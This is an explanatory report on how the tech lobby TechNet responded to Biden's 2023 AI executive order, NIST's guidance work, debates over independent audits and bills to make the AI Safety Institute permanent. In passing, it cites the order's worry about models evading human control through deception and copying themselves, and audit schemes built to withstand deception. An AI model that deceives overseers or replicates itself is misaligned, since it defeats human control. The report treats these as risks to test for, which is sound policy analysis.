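# TechNet's response to Biden's 2023 AI executive order and the NIST AI Safety Institute

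## What the 2023 order required, and who TechNet is

Executive Order 14110 was President Joe Biden's main attempt to set a federal policy on artificial intelligence. He signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. In it, Biden told agencies across much of the federal government to speed up visas for AI researchers, study AI's effect on jobs, guard against discrimination in housing and hiring, and put named officials in charge of their own use of AI.

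Two parts of the order most directly affected companies that build AI. One required developers of the largest models to report to the government. The other told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurements and standards, to write voluntary guidance for companies. TechNet, a lobbying group of US technology executives, welcomed the order and then tried to influence how the government carried it out. It took a particular interest in the guidance and in the AI Safety Institute, a testing body that the Department of Commerce announced two days after Biden signed the order.

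### TechNet and its members

TechNet is a trade association whose staff lobby for positions its member companies have endorsed. In *We are the Voice of American Innovation*, TechNet calls itself a bipartisan network of chief executives and senior executives from fields including e-commerce, finance and advanced energy. According to *Linda Moore*, TechNet's biography of its president, the association has more than 100 member companies, which employ over five million people.

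A 2023 CNET article, which TechNet reproduced, listed Amazon, Apple, Box, Cisco, Dell, eBay, Google, HP, Meta, Samsung, Verizon and Zoom among TechNet's members. TechNet has also announced as members OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to model builders. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, joined in a later group, according to TechNet's *Member Announcements*.

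These companies do not all want the same things from AI rules. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are developers, organisations that build AI models or systems, and theirs are among the largest. Amazon and Google also rent out computing power that other firms use to train their models. A company like eBay or Verizon is more often a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system, and has more reason to care about rules on hiring software or customer service than about rules on very large training runs. Moore told CEO Update, in *Moore tackles tough issues at TechNet as IT advances pose societal problems*, that all members have "the same vote". That may be true, but it is hard to tell from equal votes who sets the agenda. TechNet's executive council includes the heads of global affairs at Google and Amazon, alongside executives from smaller companies such as Box and Etsy.

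Moore has run TechNet for twelve years. She previously worked in the White House, in Congress and on five presidential campaigns. She attended the signing of the 2023 order. Under her, TechNet has built up a federal team in Washington and a programme with eight regional directors that covers all 50 state capitals. TechNet's *Benefits of Membership* lists the usual lobbying methods: meetings, letters, testimony at hearings, fundraising events, political action committees that support candidates, and an annual "fly-in", which brought member executives to see nearly 40 members of Congress in March 2026. In 2023 TechNet also launched AI for America, a $25 million publicity campaign about the benefits of AI.

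TechNet reports that its state team worked on 808 bills in 2025 and that its position prevailed 87 percent of the time. It does not explain how it counts a win. Most bills in American legislatures fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them, so a group that opposes many bills will look successful even if its lobbying has little effect. The 87 percent rate is therefore limited evidence of TechNet's influence, though the number of bills does indicate its reach.

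### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, not a statute. A president can use one to direct departments, set deadlines and exercise powers that Congress has already granted, but not to create new legal powers or funding. Section 13 of Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required agencies to act within existing law and budgets and gave nobody a right to sue the government for failing to follow the order.

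The order's wording also shows its limits. It uses "shall" for Cabinet departments, but its definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators, so the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, "is encouraged to consider" using its powers over AI.

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders. Trump revoked the 2023 order in item 2(ggg) of his own order, according to a note to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. For a policy to survive a change of president more securely, Congress has to codify it, or write it into statute.

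### The binding part: reports on the largest models

Biden needed a statute that let him impose a duty on private companies, and he chose the Defense Production Act of 1950. Congress passed it to let presidents direct industry towards the needs of national defence. The act allows the government to demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can supply those needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, had long used this power to survey defence suppliers. Section 4.2 of the order applied the same power to AI.

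The duty fell on companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This is the order's term for a powerful general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, public health or safety. The full definition covers models with broad training data, a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Such a model must also perform well at dangerous tasks, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples:

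- helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against many targets;
- evading human control through deception.

A developer could not escape the definition by adding safeguards that stop users from reaching those abilities.

Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights (the parameters, which anyone who steals them can run), and how they protected training and the weights from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing that tries to make a system fail or misbehave. Until NIST had written guidance on such tests, companies had to report any relevant tests they had already run, including tests of whether a model could copy itself or help someone obtain biological weapons. Owners of very large computing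 clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

Whether a model is dangerous is hard to know before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce could define something better. The reporting line was 10^26 operations, counting every elementary calculation performed in training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the line was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. For clusters it was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that line, running perfectly, would need

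10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about eleven and a half days, to train a model up to the threshold. Real clusters fall short of their theoretical maximum and would take longer.

Commerce first used the power on 26 January 2024, when BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed making the reporting regular in a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop. BIS would keep the answers confidential.

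BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that the total work would take 5,000 hours a year. It also acknowledged that the 10^26 threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. TechNet has more than 100 member companies, so the rule would have directly affected only a small fraction of them.

BIS justified the proposal on defence grounds, as the statute required. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were adopting AI, so the government had to know which models existed, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage them. This reasoning applies directly to a model that might end up in a missile launcher, but less directly to testing whether a chatbot can help an amateur make a pathogen. To justify such tests, BIS argued that the government must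 prepare the defence industry for what adversaries might do with these models. BIS officials presented the exercise as an extension of their existing industrial surveys.

The order required companies to disclose information. They did not need a licence to train a model, and no test result would by itself have barred a release. The order also did not require private developers to commission an independent audit, which is an assessment by a party other than the company that built or runs the system.

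Commerce appears never to have finalized or formally withdrawn the rule, based on the public record. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a tracker of AI legislation, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order two months later, which halted the reporting requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The January 2024 survey had taken place, but the quarterly system never started. Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity, signed in June 2026, does not compel companies to share information about their latest models either, according to Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

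A less noticed part of the order relied on a second statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Biden told Commerce to propose binding rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. These rules would affect TechNet members such as Amazon and Google even if they didn't train such models themselves.

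### The guidance NIST had to write

The order's AI safety provisions mostly called for guidance. NIST's influence comes from writing documents that engineers, buyers and regulators find useful enough to adopt, since it does not license products or fine companies.

The best known of these in AI is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023 as a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems. It divides the work into four functions. An organisation sets responsibilities and policies ("govern"), works out where and how a system could do harm ("map"), assesses those risks ("measure") and acts on them ("manage").

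The order gave NIST new work on AI in sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11, among others. Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to:

- write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content;
- write a companion to its existing guide to secure software development;
- begin work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
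- set guidelines for red-teaming.

Section 4.5 required the Commerce Department to report on how to label, detect and trace AI-generated content, and Section 11 required it to produce a plan for promoting AI standards abroad. NIST contributed to both.

In December 2023, NIST (2023) published a request for information, with replies limited to 25 pages and due by 2 February 2024. Among other things, the agency asked which duties should fall to developers, deployers and end users, and what red-teaming would cost small and large organisations. Anyone could reply, but in practice a process like this favours groups with staff who can write 25 technical pages in six weeks, including trade associations.

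The guidance was voluntary, but the order provided ways to attach requirements to it. Once NIST had published its red-teaming guidelines, companies under the reporting duty would have to disclose how their models performed in tests based on them. Section 4.3 told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the AI RMF into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure such as power and water, and told officials to take steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. Section 10 drew on the same framework for the minimum practices that federal agencies must follow when their use of AI affects people's rights or safety, and it called for recommendations on applying those practices to AI that agencies buy. A company selling to the government could therefore have to follow voluntary guidance as a condition of sale. Industry therefore had a strong interest in who wrote these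 documents and how detailed they were.

Section 4.1 also made "promoting consensus industry standards" an aim of NIST's guidelines. Committees write such standards, and companies usually hold many of the seats. From the start, then, Biden's order included a preference for standards written with industry.

### Where the AI Safety Institute came from

The order's text never mentions an AI Safety Institute, though news reports often credit the order with creating one. The most similar body in the text is an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, a separate committee that advises the Department of Homeland Security.

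The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute separately from the order, on 1 November 2023, the date given in Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The department said it would set up the institute through NIST, "at the direction of President Biden", to support the duties the order had given it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain that week for an international summit on AI safety, where the British government presented its own institute. Bloomberg Government's statement that the order "prompted the creation" of the American institute is about right.

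The Commerce Department assigned the institute to evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide researchers with places to run tests. It gave the institute no power to compel a company to submit a model. Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

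Industry was involved in the work early on. In February 2024, NIST (2024) named the first members of a consortium attached to the institute. They included Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, the testing group Apollo Research and, provisionally, the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. By the order's first anniversary, the Department of Commerce counted about 280 members.

Because the Commerce Department had created the institute by its own decision, revoking the order did not by itself close it. The institute survived until June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it and revised its mission. It was also vulnerable, because no statute required Commerce to keep an AI Safety Institute, fund it, or have it test anything.

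## TechNet's welcome for the order and its case for voluntary standards

The week before Biden signed the order, TechNet published its own plan for regulating AI, the five-page Federal AI Policy Framework. In the press release, TechNet said it expected the order the following Monday. Most of the arguments in TechNet's later letters to federal agencies already appear in the framework, some word for word.

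TechNet accepted new rules that filled gaps in existing law, if they dealt with "known or rationally-anticipated harms". It supported telling users when AI had generated content, and it accepted mandatory transparency or audit reports for high-risk uses. It also wanted one federal coordinator to keep AI rules consistent across agencies. It recommended the AI RMF as a voluntary model for managing AI systems from design to use.

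TechNet wanted extra disclosure only for applications that no existing regulatory structure covered, and only where misuse or failure would be reasonably likely to cause loss of life or liberty or have significant legal effects. A hiring tool would probably be exempt because employment law already covers it. A general-purpose model is harder to classify because TechNet judged risk by how someone uses a system, and such a model has no single use. Biden's order, by contrast, based its reporting duty on the computing power used in training, regardless of what the developer planned to do with the model.

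Several of TechNet's requests required action by Congress. It asked for a national privacy law, funding for a shared research facility called the National AI Research Resource, and a visa for foreign students with advanced science and technology degrees from American universities. It also wanted a single federal framework to replace differing state laws. That implies preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject, and Biden could not have achieved it just by ordering agencies to act. TechNet also opposed letting individuals sue over AI harms.

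### What Moore praised

Moore warmly welcomed the order on 30 October 2023. She said it would "strengthen America's AI leadership", citing training for workers, attracting talented people from abroad, wider access to research computing, stronger cyber defences, and better health care and education. TechNet had long campaigned for the first two, and none of the items she cited placed a duty on AI developers.

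She did not mention the duty to report large training runs and safety tests to the government, though it was a prominent part of the order. The Washington Times (2023) described the order that day as an attempt to contain AI's dangers by making companies share test results.

Moore told Scripps News the next day that the order would "definitely put in place new regulations" and repeated what she called a saying among technology companies, that AI is "too important not to regulate". When discussing testing, however, she talked about the voluntary commitments that companies had already made to the White House. In an interview with the New York Times's DealBook, which TechNet later circulated, she said the administration was "providing a really good foundation for A.I. policy" while Congress was deadlocked.

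The omission is weak evidence of TechNet's views, because a short press statement leaves things out and a group that welcomes an order will pick the parts its members like. BIS later took public comments on its proposed reporting rule, until 11 October 2024, but a web search turns up none from TechNet. TechNet may not have filed a comment, or its comment may be hard to find. Its position on the rule is therefore unknown, and it cannot be inferred from other trade associations' comments.

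### How other groups reacted

NetChoice, another trade association, attacked the order. Its vice president, Carl Szabo, called it an "AI red tape wish list" that would keep new companies out of the market, according to Axios. Both associations argued that existing laws already dealt with many concerns about AI, but TechNet publicly welcomed the order. Amazon, Google and Meta belonged to both associations, so their membership of TechNet is weak evidence of whether they liked the order.

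The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) had a mixed response. Tom Quaadman, who ran its technology centre, called the order a step towards a risk-based framework and liked its provisions on skilled workers and standards. But he complained that short, overlapping deadlines would limit outside input, and he warned regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission not to use the order to exceed their powers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was more critical. He said the administration seemed ready to turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI", according to The Washington Times. He had some grounds for this, since Biden had told officials to take steps towards making parts of the guidance for critical infrastructure mandatory.

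Accountable Tech, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, supported the order and wanted Congress to go further. Its director, Nicole Gill, praised the order's "premarket testing requirements" in *Statement on President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023). That phrase overstates the order, which did not require developers to pass any test before releasing a model.

### The letters to the budget office and NIST

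TechNet made its more detailed requests in letters to the agencies carrying out the order. On 5 December 2023, TechNet (2023) commented on a draft memorandum about the government's own use of AI, which mattered to TechNet's members as suppliers. The draft came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate. TechNet welcomed the plan for chief AI officers, who would remove barriers to using AI and promote its benefits inside each agency, but it had two main objections.

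According to TechNet, OMB wanted agencies to review when people should be able to opt out of an AI system. TechNet objected that requiring a manual version of every automated system was neither feasible nor practical, and would weaken the business case for advanced AI. But by TechNet's own account, OMB had not asked for that. TechNet's narrower request, that the need for a manual alternative depend on the known risks of each use, is easier to defend.

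TechNet's other objection was to OMB's category of "rights-impacting" AI, which covered systems whose output is the basis for decisions about access to critical services, including health care and finance. TechNet feared the category would include harmless tools, such as software that sorts expenses for tax purposes, but sorting someone's expenses probably doesn't decide their access to finance. TechNet gave a better example from the workplace, where OMB presumed that certain uses of AI affected rights. It pointed out that some employers use AI to schedule an experienced manager on the same shift as a new employee.

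Later that month NIST issued its request for information. In a letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and 11 other associations asked for at least 60 days beyond the deadline of 2 February 2024, citing the complexity of the questions and the holidays. The complaint was reasonable, but NIST's main guidance was due in late July, and an extension to 2 April would have left NIST about 16 weeks after the last comments instead of 25. NIST seems not to have agreed, since TechNet and nearly everyone else on its list of more than 240 submissions filed by the original date or a day late. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all filed separately, so TechNet's submission is best read as what its members could agree on.

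TechNet (2024) used about five of the 25 pages allowed. NIST had said it was especially interested in "specific and actionable" information, but TechNet mostly set out principles and gave no figures, even on the cost of red-teaming.

TechNet first said that NIST's guidance should work within existing law and not try to extend it. It pointed out that anti-discrimination laws already apply when an employer or lender uses AI, as four federal enforcement bodies had confirmed in a joint statement in April 2023. This is a good argument against a duplicate discrimination rule, but it has less bearing on NIST's red-teaming work. Laws against hacking punish people who misuse a model, but they don't give developers a way to test before release whether the model would help those people.

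TechNet asked NIST to write its generative AI guidance in collaboration with industry and researchers, as it had done with the AI RMF, and to plan for turning the guidance into an international technical standard. It also wanted precise definitions of terms such as red-teaming, field testing and provenance tracking (recording where content came from), consistent with the work of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, an international committee on AI standards.

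Like TechNet, *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon et al., 2024) asked NIST to define red-teaming, because practitioners used the word for many different techniques. The paper was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a nonprofit research group. Until the term has a fixed meaning, the public learns very little from a company's claim that it has red-teamed its model.

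TechNet also asked NIST to divide duties among developers, deployers and users, but did not say who should do what. Doing so would have been hard because its members included both model builders and their corporate customers. Ee and colleagues, by contrast, wanted developers to carry most of the responsibility for the safety of dual-use foundation models, partly because fixing problems early in development costs less and deals with their causes.

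TechNet had changed its advice on how to define AI. In October 2023 it used the AI RMF's definition. In November the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) updated a definition that NIST had drawn on, and TechNet switched to the new version. The OECD's updated definition describes a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It includes "content" among the outputs and allows for implicit objectives, so it fits chatbots better.

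TechNet's reason was consistency. It complained, reasonably, that the AI RMF and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, another voluntary document, confused businesses by defining AI differently.

### Standards beyond the United States

In April 2024 NIST published a draft plan for promoting AI standards abroad, and TechNet (2024) replied on 30 May. It asked that standards rest on scientific evidence "and not policy preferences", and worried that the social considerations in NIST's draft could distract from consistent methods of evaluation. It also said that standards must take account of market needs, or companies won't adopt them.

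These requests are hard to reconcile. Neither market demand nor social concern is a scientific finding, and measurement alone cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. TechNet had a stronger case for performance-based standards, which set the result a system must achieve and leave the method open. AI changes quickly, so a standard that prescribes one technique may soon be out of date. Ee and colleagues had given NIST similar advice about testing for dangerous capabilities.

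TechNet argued that industry should lead the writing of standards because private companies have much of the expertise and computing power in advanced AI. It also wanted the government to consult companies before discussing standards in government-only forums. Companies' expertise and computing power are a good reason to involve them in writing standards, but a weaker reason to let them lead, since they also have the most to gain from standards that are easy to meet.

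In the letter, TechNet said regulators could use international standards as "guideposts" for flexible rules. Moore was firmer in TechNet's press release, which quoted her as wanting any new global standards to "remain voluntary". The two positions are compatible, but the letter leaves more room for later regulation. NIST revised the plan that July after receiving 57 comments, according to *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025). TechNet's influence is hard to isolate among that many comments.

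### Whether to require independent audits

TechNet's clearest objection, to mandatory independent audits, predated the order. In June 2023, TechNet (2023) called a mandate "premature" in a letter to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was preparing a report on AI accountability. It said that AI auditors lacked an established credential system like the one in financial services, and that the internal audits of some sophisticated developers "far surpass third-party options". It added that a mandate imposed too early could lead to national security threats, theft of trade secrets and inaccurate reports.

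TechNet repeated this passage almost word for word in its October framework. In February 2024, it made a shorter case to NIST, keeping the warnings about trade secrets and inaccurate reports but dropping the points about credentials, internal audits and national security. It argued that a mandate should wait for technical standards and for agreed ways of checking whether a company meets them.

TechNet had offered no evidence that internal audits were superior, and even an excellent internal audit leaves outsiders relying on the company's word. The concern about accuracy is more persuasive, because without an agreed test, two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same model, and a favourable report could mislead buyers more than no report at all.

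Some supporters of mandatory audits shared part of that worry. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), filed with NTIA on the same day as TechNet's letter, the privacy group EPIC warned that certificates might lead consumers to think a system was free of risk. It still opposed deploying any AI system without "rigorous, independent, and regular testing". EPIC was concerned about incentives and, citing the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman, argued that companies interpret vague, procedural rules in ways that protect themselves from liability. It wanted the government to address the shortage of qualified auditors by funding them.

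Ee and colleagues dealt more directly with trade secrets. They wanted outsiders to verify developers' claims and look for problems that developers had missed, but they accepted that deep access to a model creates a security risk. They suggested structured access, in which evaluators examine and even modify a model through a controlled interface that doesn't expose its weights. Other material an auditor might want to see, such as internal emails and incident records, would still need confidentiality rules.

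However, they asked NIST only to recommend outside scrutiny, not to impose a legal duty. Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, did the same in *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments*. A person could accept both recommendations and still agree with TechNet that a mandate was premature. Only EPIC's proposal conflicted with TechNet's position.

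In March 2024, NTIA (2024) took a position closer to EPIC's. It recommended that federal agencies require independent audits of high-risk models and systems, and that the government work with outside groups on audit guidelines and certificates for auditors. NTIA treated TechNet's point about missing credentials as a reason to create them. The main disagreement is whether to require audits now or wait, as TechNet wanted, for the audit market to mature. If no company has to buy an audit, few people will train as auditors and that market may never develop, though some early audits will probably be poor if the mandate comes first.

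Illinois has since mandated audits without waiting for agreed standards. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that made it the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors check whether a company has followed its own published safety framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). This largely avoids the need for agreed standards, but a company with a weak framework could follow it and pass. On trade secrets, the law gives auditors access to all the material they need and binds them to the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026).

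OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both joined TechNet, backed the Illinois law, MLex (2026) reported in September. Few companies have more to lose from leaked trade secrets, so their support considerably weakens the trade-secret objection. TechNet may still have been right to call a mandate premature in 2023 or early 2024, when outside assessment was less developed. The two companies also supported California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up standards and infrastructure for independent assessments and auditors, an approach closer to the sequence TechNet had asked for.

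*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, found that even the best third-party assessments of AI lacked key features that are standard in more established industries. It proposed four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

In late July, DLA Piper said the Illinois law was still the only American AI law that required a third-party audit. Two members of Congress had released a bipartisan draft bill that would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. Those licences would be similar to the credentials TechNet found missing in 2023. The Trump administration promised a voluntary assessment scheme in June, but by September critics were faulting it for keeping the details private, according to MLex.

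## TechNet's campaign to make the AI Safety Institute permanent

No statute established the AI Safety Institute, and this became a practical worry in 2024 because Donald Trump had promised to repeal the 2023 order if he returned to the presidency. Only Congress could give the institute a mission that a new administration could not rewrite on its own. TechNet endorsed two bills that would have done so.

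### The two bills

Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* on 18 April 2024, with Republican Todd Young as her main partner. The committee passed an amended version on 31 July. Its press release, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, listed three Republicans among the bill's seven leaders.

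Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* on 9 September with Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and the senior members of both parties on the House Science Committee. The committee approved it two days later. The committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Scale AI among the bill's supporters, but not TechNet. Google therefore appears to have backed the bill before its trade association did.

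| | Senate bill, as amended in committee | House bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Start | Within 90 days | When Congress provided money |
| Main task | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways to assess AI | Advance measurement science and support voluntary standards |
| Testing | Assess systems using public or volunteered information; support red-teaming | May evaluate and benchmark systems |
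| Companies' information | Only the institute and the company may see what the company marks confidential | No agency may use it to regulate the company that supplied it |
| Money | No sum named | $10 million for 2025 |
| Expiry | None for the institute | After six years |
| New enforcement powers | None | None |

Neither bill would have let the government compel a company to submit a model. The Senate committee softened Cantwell's original text, which required the institute to "perform regular benchmarking and capability evaluations", including red-teaming where its director thought it appropriate. The amended version left most hands-on testing to a separate seven-year programme run with the Department of Energy. That programme would have prioritised dangers such as automated cyberattacks and biological weapons, and makers of foundation models could have volunteered their models for testing.

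Both bills also relied on a special authority that lets NIST hire a limited number of technical experts. The Senate bill raised the limit from 15 to 30 and extended the authority to 2035, while the House bill kept the limit at 15 and extended the authority by two years. *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?* (Tsalidis and Klein, 2024) treated these limits as each body's total staff and called even 30 "extremely restrictive". The limits seem to cover only hires made under the special authority, so the comparison probably makes both bodies look smaller than they would have been.

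Neither bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The House bill stopped after committee approval, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*. Cantwell formally reported the Senate bill on 18 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended and both bills lapsed. Obernolte tried again in June 2026 with the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would also establish a federal AI centre.

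### TechNet's case to Congress

TechNet announced its support for the two bills in the autumn of 2024. Moore said the institute would give the country "a robust, scientific approach to mitigating potential risks". TechNet also pointed out that several of its members belonged to the institute's consortium. Both bills provided for such a consortium, and the Senate version would have required the director of NIST to consult it at least once a quarter. A permanent institute would therefore have given companies a lasting role in writing its guidance.

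TechNet made a fuller case on 31 October, when its executive vice president, Carl Holshouser, wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate. TechNet (2024) wanted Congress to codify the institute before the year ended, during its final session after the election.

Holshouser's best argument was that a statute would give the institute long-term stability while keeping it under congressional oversight. Tsalidis and Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, also thought a statute would let researchers begin long projects without fear of losing their authority halfway through. But a statute doesn't guarantee a budget; the House bill authorised money for only one year, and Congress would still have had to appropriate it.

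TechNet wanted the institute to focus on "advancing measurement science for assessing AI models", which means finding reliable ways to measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The field needs these methods because laboratories that test for the same danger in different ways can't easily compare results. The Department of Commerce had also asked the institute to evaluate the most advanced models itself, but TechNet did not mention that job in its letter.

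TechNet also argued in the letter that a permanent institute would strengthen American influence abroad. It said it was watching Britain's AI Safety Institute, the European Union's AI Act and Singapore's national strategy, and it wanted American measurement scientists to be able to promote American standards in international forums. A permanent institute would have made those scientists more credible representatives, though other governments could still have preferred their own standards.

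Moore commented again on international work in November 2024, when the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. She said TechNet was "grateful" that the government had convened it, and welcomed coordination among international experts. Her statement was friendlier than the letter's language about American leadership, but it made no specific proposals for the network.

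### The request for preemption

In its letter, TechNet discussed state laws before turning to the institute. It asked for "full federal preemption" and said it was tracking 473 state AI bills, up from 69 in 2023. It argued that differing state rules would divert money from research to compliance, and that small companies would suffer most because they have fewer lawyers.

The concern about small companies is reasonable, but 473 is the number of bills. A company has to comply only with those that become law and apply to it, and the letter did not give the number that had passed.

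Neither of the two bills TechNet endorsed would have displaced state AI laws in general or created binding federal rules to replace them. The House bill would, however, have stopped state agencies from using information that companies gave to NIST. TechNet asked for "a single federal standard" and clear legal responsibilities, but did not say what the standard should require. If Congress had combined these bills with full preemption and done nothing else, it would have replaced state rules with a voluntary federal programme. TechNet's letter did not ask for exactly that, but did not rule it out.

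### The coalition letters

Another trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), led the broader campaign for the institute together with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit advocacy group. They sent their first letter to congressional committee leaders on 29 July 2024, two days before the Senate committee's vote. More than 45 organisations signed it, according to *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024). TechNet did not sign, although its members Amazon and Meta did. TechNet may not yet have settled its position, so its absence is not evidence that it opposed the institute.

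TechNet did sign the second letter, which ITI and ARI (2024) sent to congressional leaders on 21 October. So did Google, Anthropic, Lockheed Martin and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The signatories asked Congress to reconcile the two bills and fund an institute for research and "pre-deployment testing and evaluation". They warned that other countries might otherwise write the rules for AI, and they did not mention preemption.

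In its own letter ten days later, TechNet also asked for preemption and described the institute's work as measurement science. The letter left out testing before release, but TechNet had already endorsed that by signing the coalition letter, so the omission may mean little. Still, Congress could have met the request in TechNet's own letter with an institute that designed tests and left companies to run them.

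### Objections from both sides

Some critics of the 2023 order feared that voluntary guidance would turn into regulation. The House bill addressed this fear by barring federal, state, local and tribal agencies from using information a company gave NIST to regulate that company. The argument for the ban is that a company will be reluctant to reveal a dangerous flaw if regulators can use the information against it.

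Tsalidis and Klein called the ban "highly risky". They argued that governments might be unable to act if a company's own information revealed an urgent danger. The Senate bill had no such ban, but it let companies decide what was confidential and kept that material inside the institute, so regulators would have seen little of it except as aggregated and anonymised data. Tsalidis and Klein thought confidentiality was appropriate for a voluntary scheme, but wanted an exception that would let the institute warn agencies such as the Department of Defense. That seems a sensible compromise, because it would protect ordinary trade secrets without requiring the institute to keep quiet about a serious threat.

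Tsalidis and Klein also worried that industry could capture the institute. The Senate bill would have created a foundation to collect private donations to support NIST's work. They warned that corporate donors might steer research towards their own interests, and that Congress might cut public funding if donations rose. They wanted donations to pay only for additional research, under close oversight.

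Conservatives had different concerns about the institute's direction. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, secured an amendment to stop federal agencies promoting certain ideas, including that developers should design AI in an "equitable" way. Tsalidis and Klein objected that this could obstruct useful research, including work on political bias in AI systems. They also criticised a provision that shut China out of the bill's proposed alliances on AI standards until the US Trade Representative found that China was meeting its World Trade Organization commitments. They believed China already learned from the United States, where companies often publish their models openly, and gave little back.

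The broadest complaint about both bills was that they relied on voluntary cooperation, which would probably limit what either body could achieve. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to work with the institute on testing, so a voluntary system could attract important developers. But a developer could refuse or withdraw, and one with poor safeguards would have the most reason to do so. The Future of Life Institute had still signed the July letter because it preferred a weak permanent institute to one that a new administration could abolish.

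### Who is responsible for misuse

While Congress considered the bills, TechNet criticised some of the institute's work. In July 2024 the institute published a draft guide for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). It dealt with deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon, attack computer networks or produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

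The draft recommended that a developer first list the ways an attacker might misuse a model. Before training the model, the developer would estimate its dangerous abilities by comparing it with existing models, and decide how much risk was unacceptable. It would also protect the model from theft, test it, make sure the risk was under control before release, and then watch for misuse. The guidance was voluntary, and each developer set its own limit on risk.

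Moore praised NIST's collaboration with industry but said the draft "falls short in clarifying" the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. TechNet did not specify which duties each group should have, either in this statement or in its February letter to NIST.

Other trade associations made the same objection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the draft put "unrealistic responsibilities" on developers and left out other essential participants. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, wanted appropriate responsibilities for deployers and for companies between developers and deployers.

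The institute had said its draft focused on a model's initial developer because that company has the most influence over the model's abilities, its safeguards and how others get access to it. The institute acknowledged that deployers, outside evaluators and others had important roles, but said they were outside the draft's focus.

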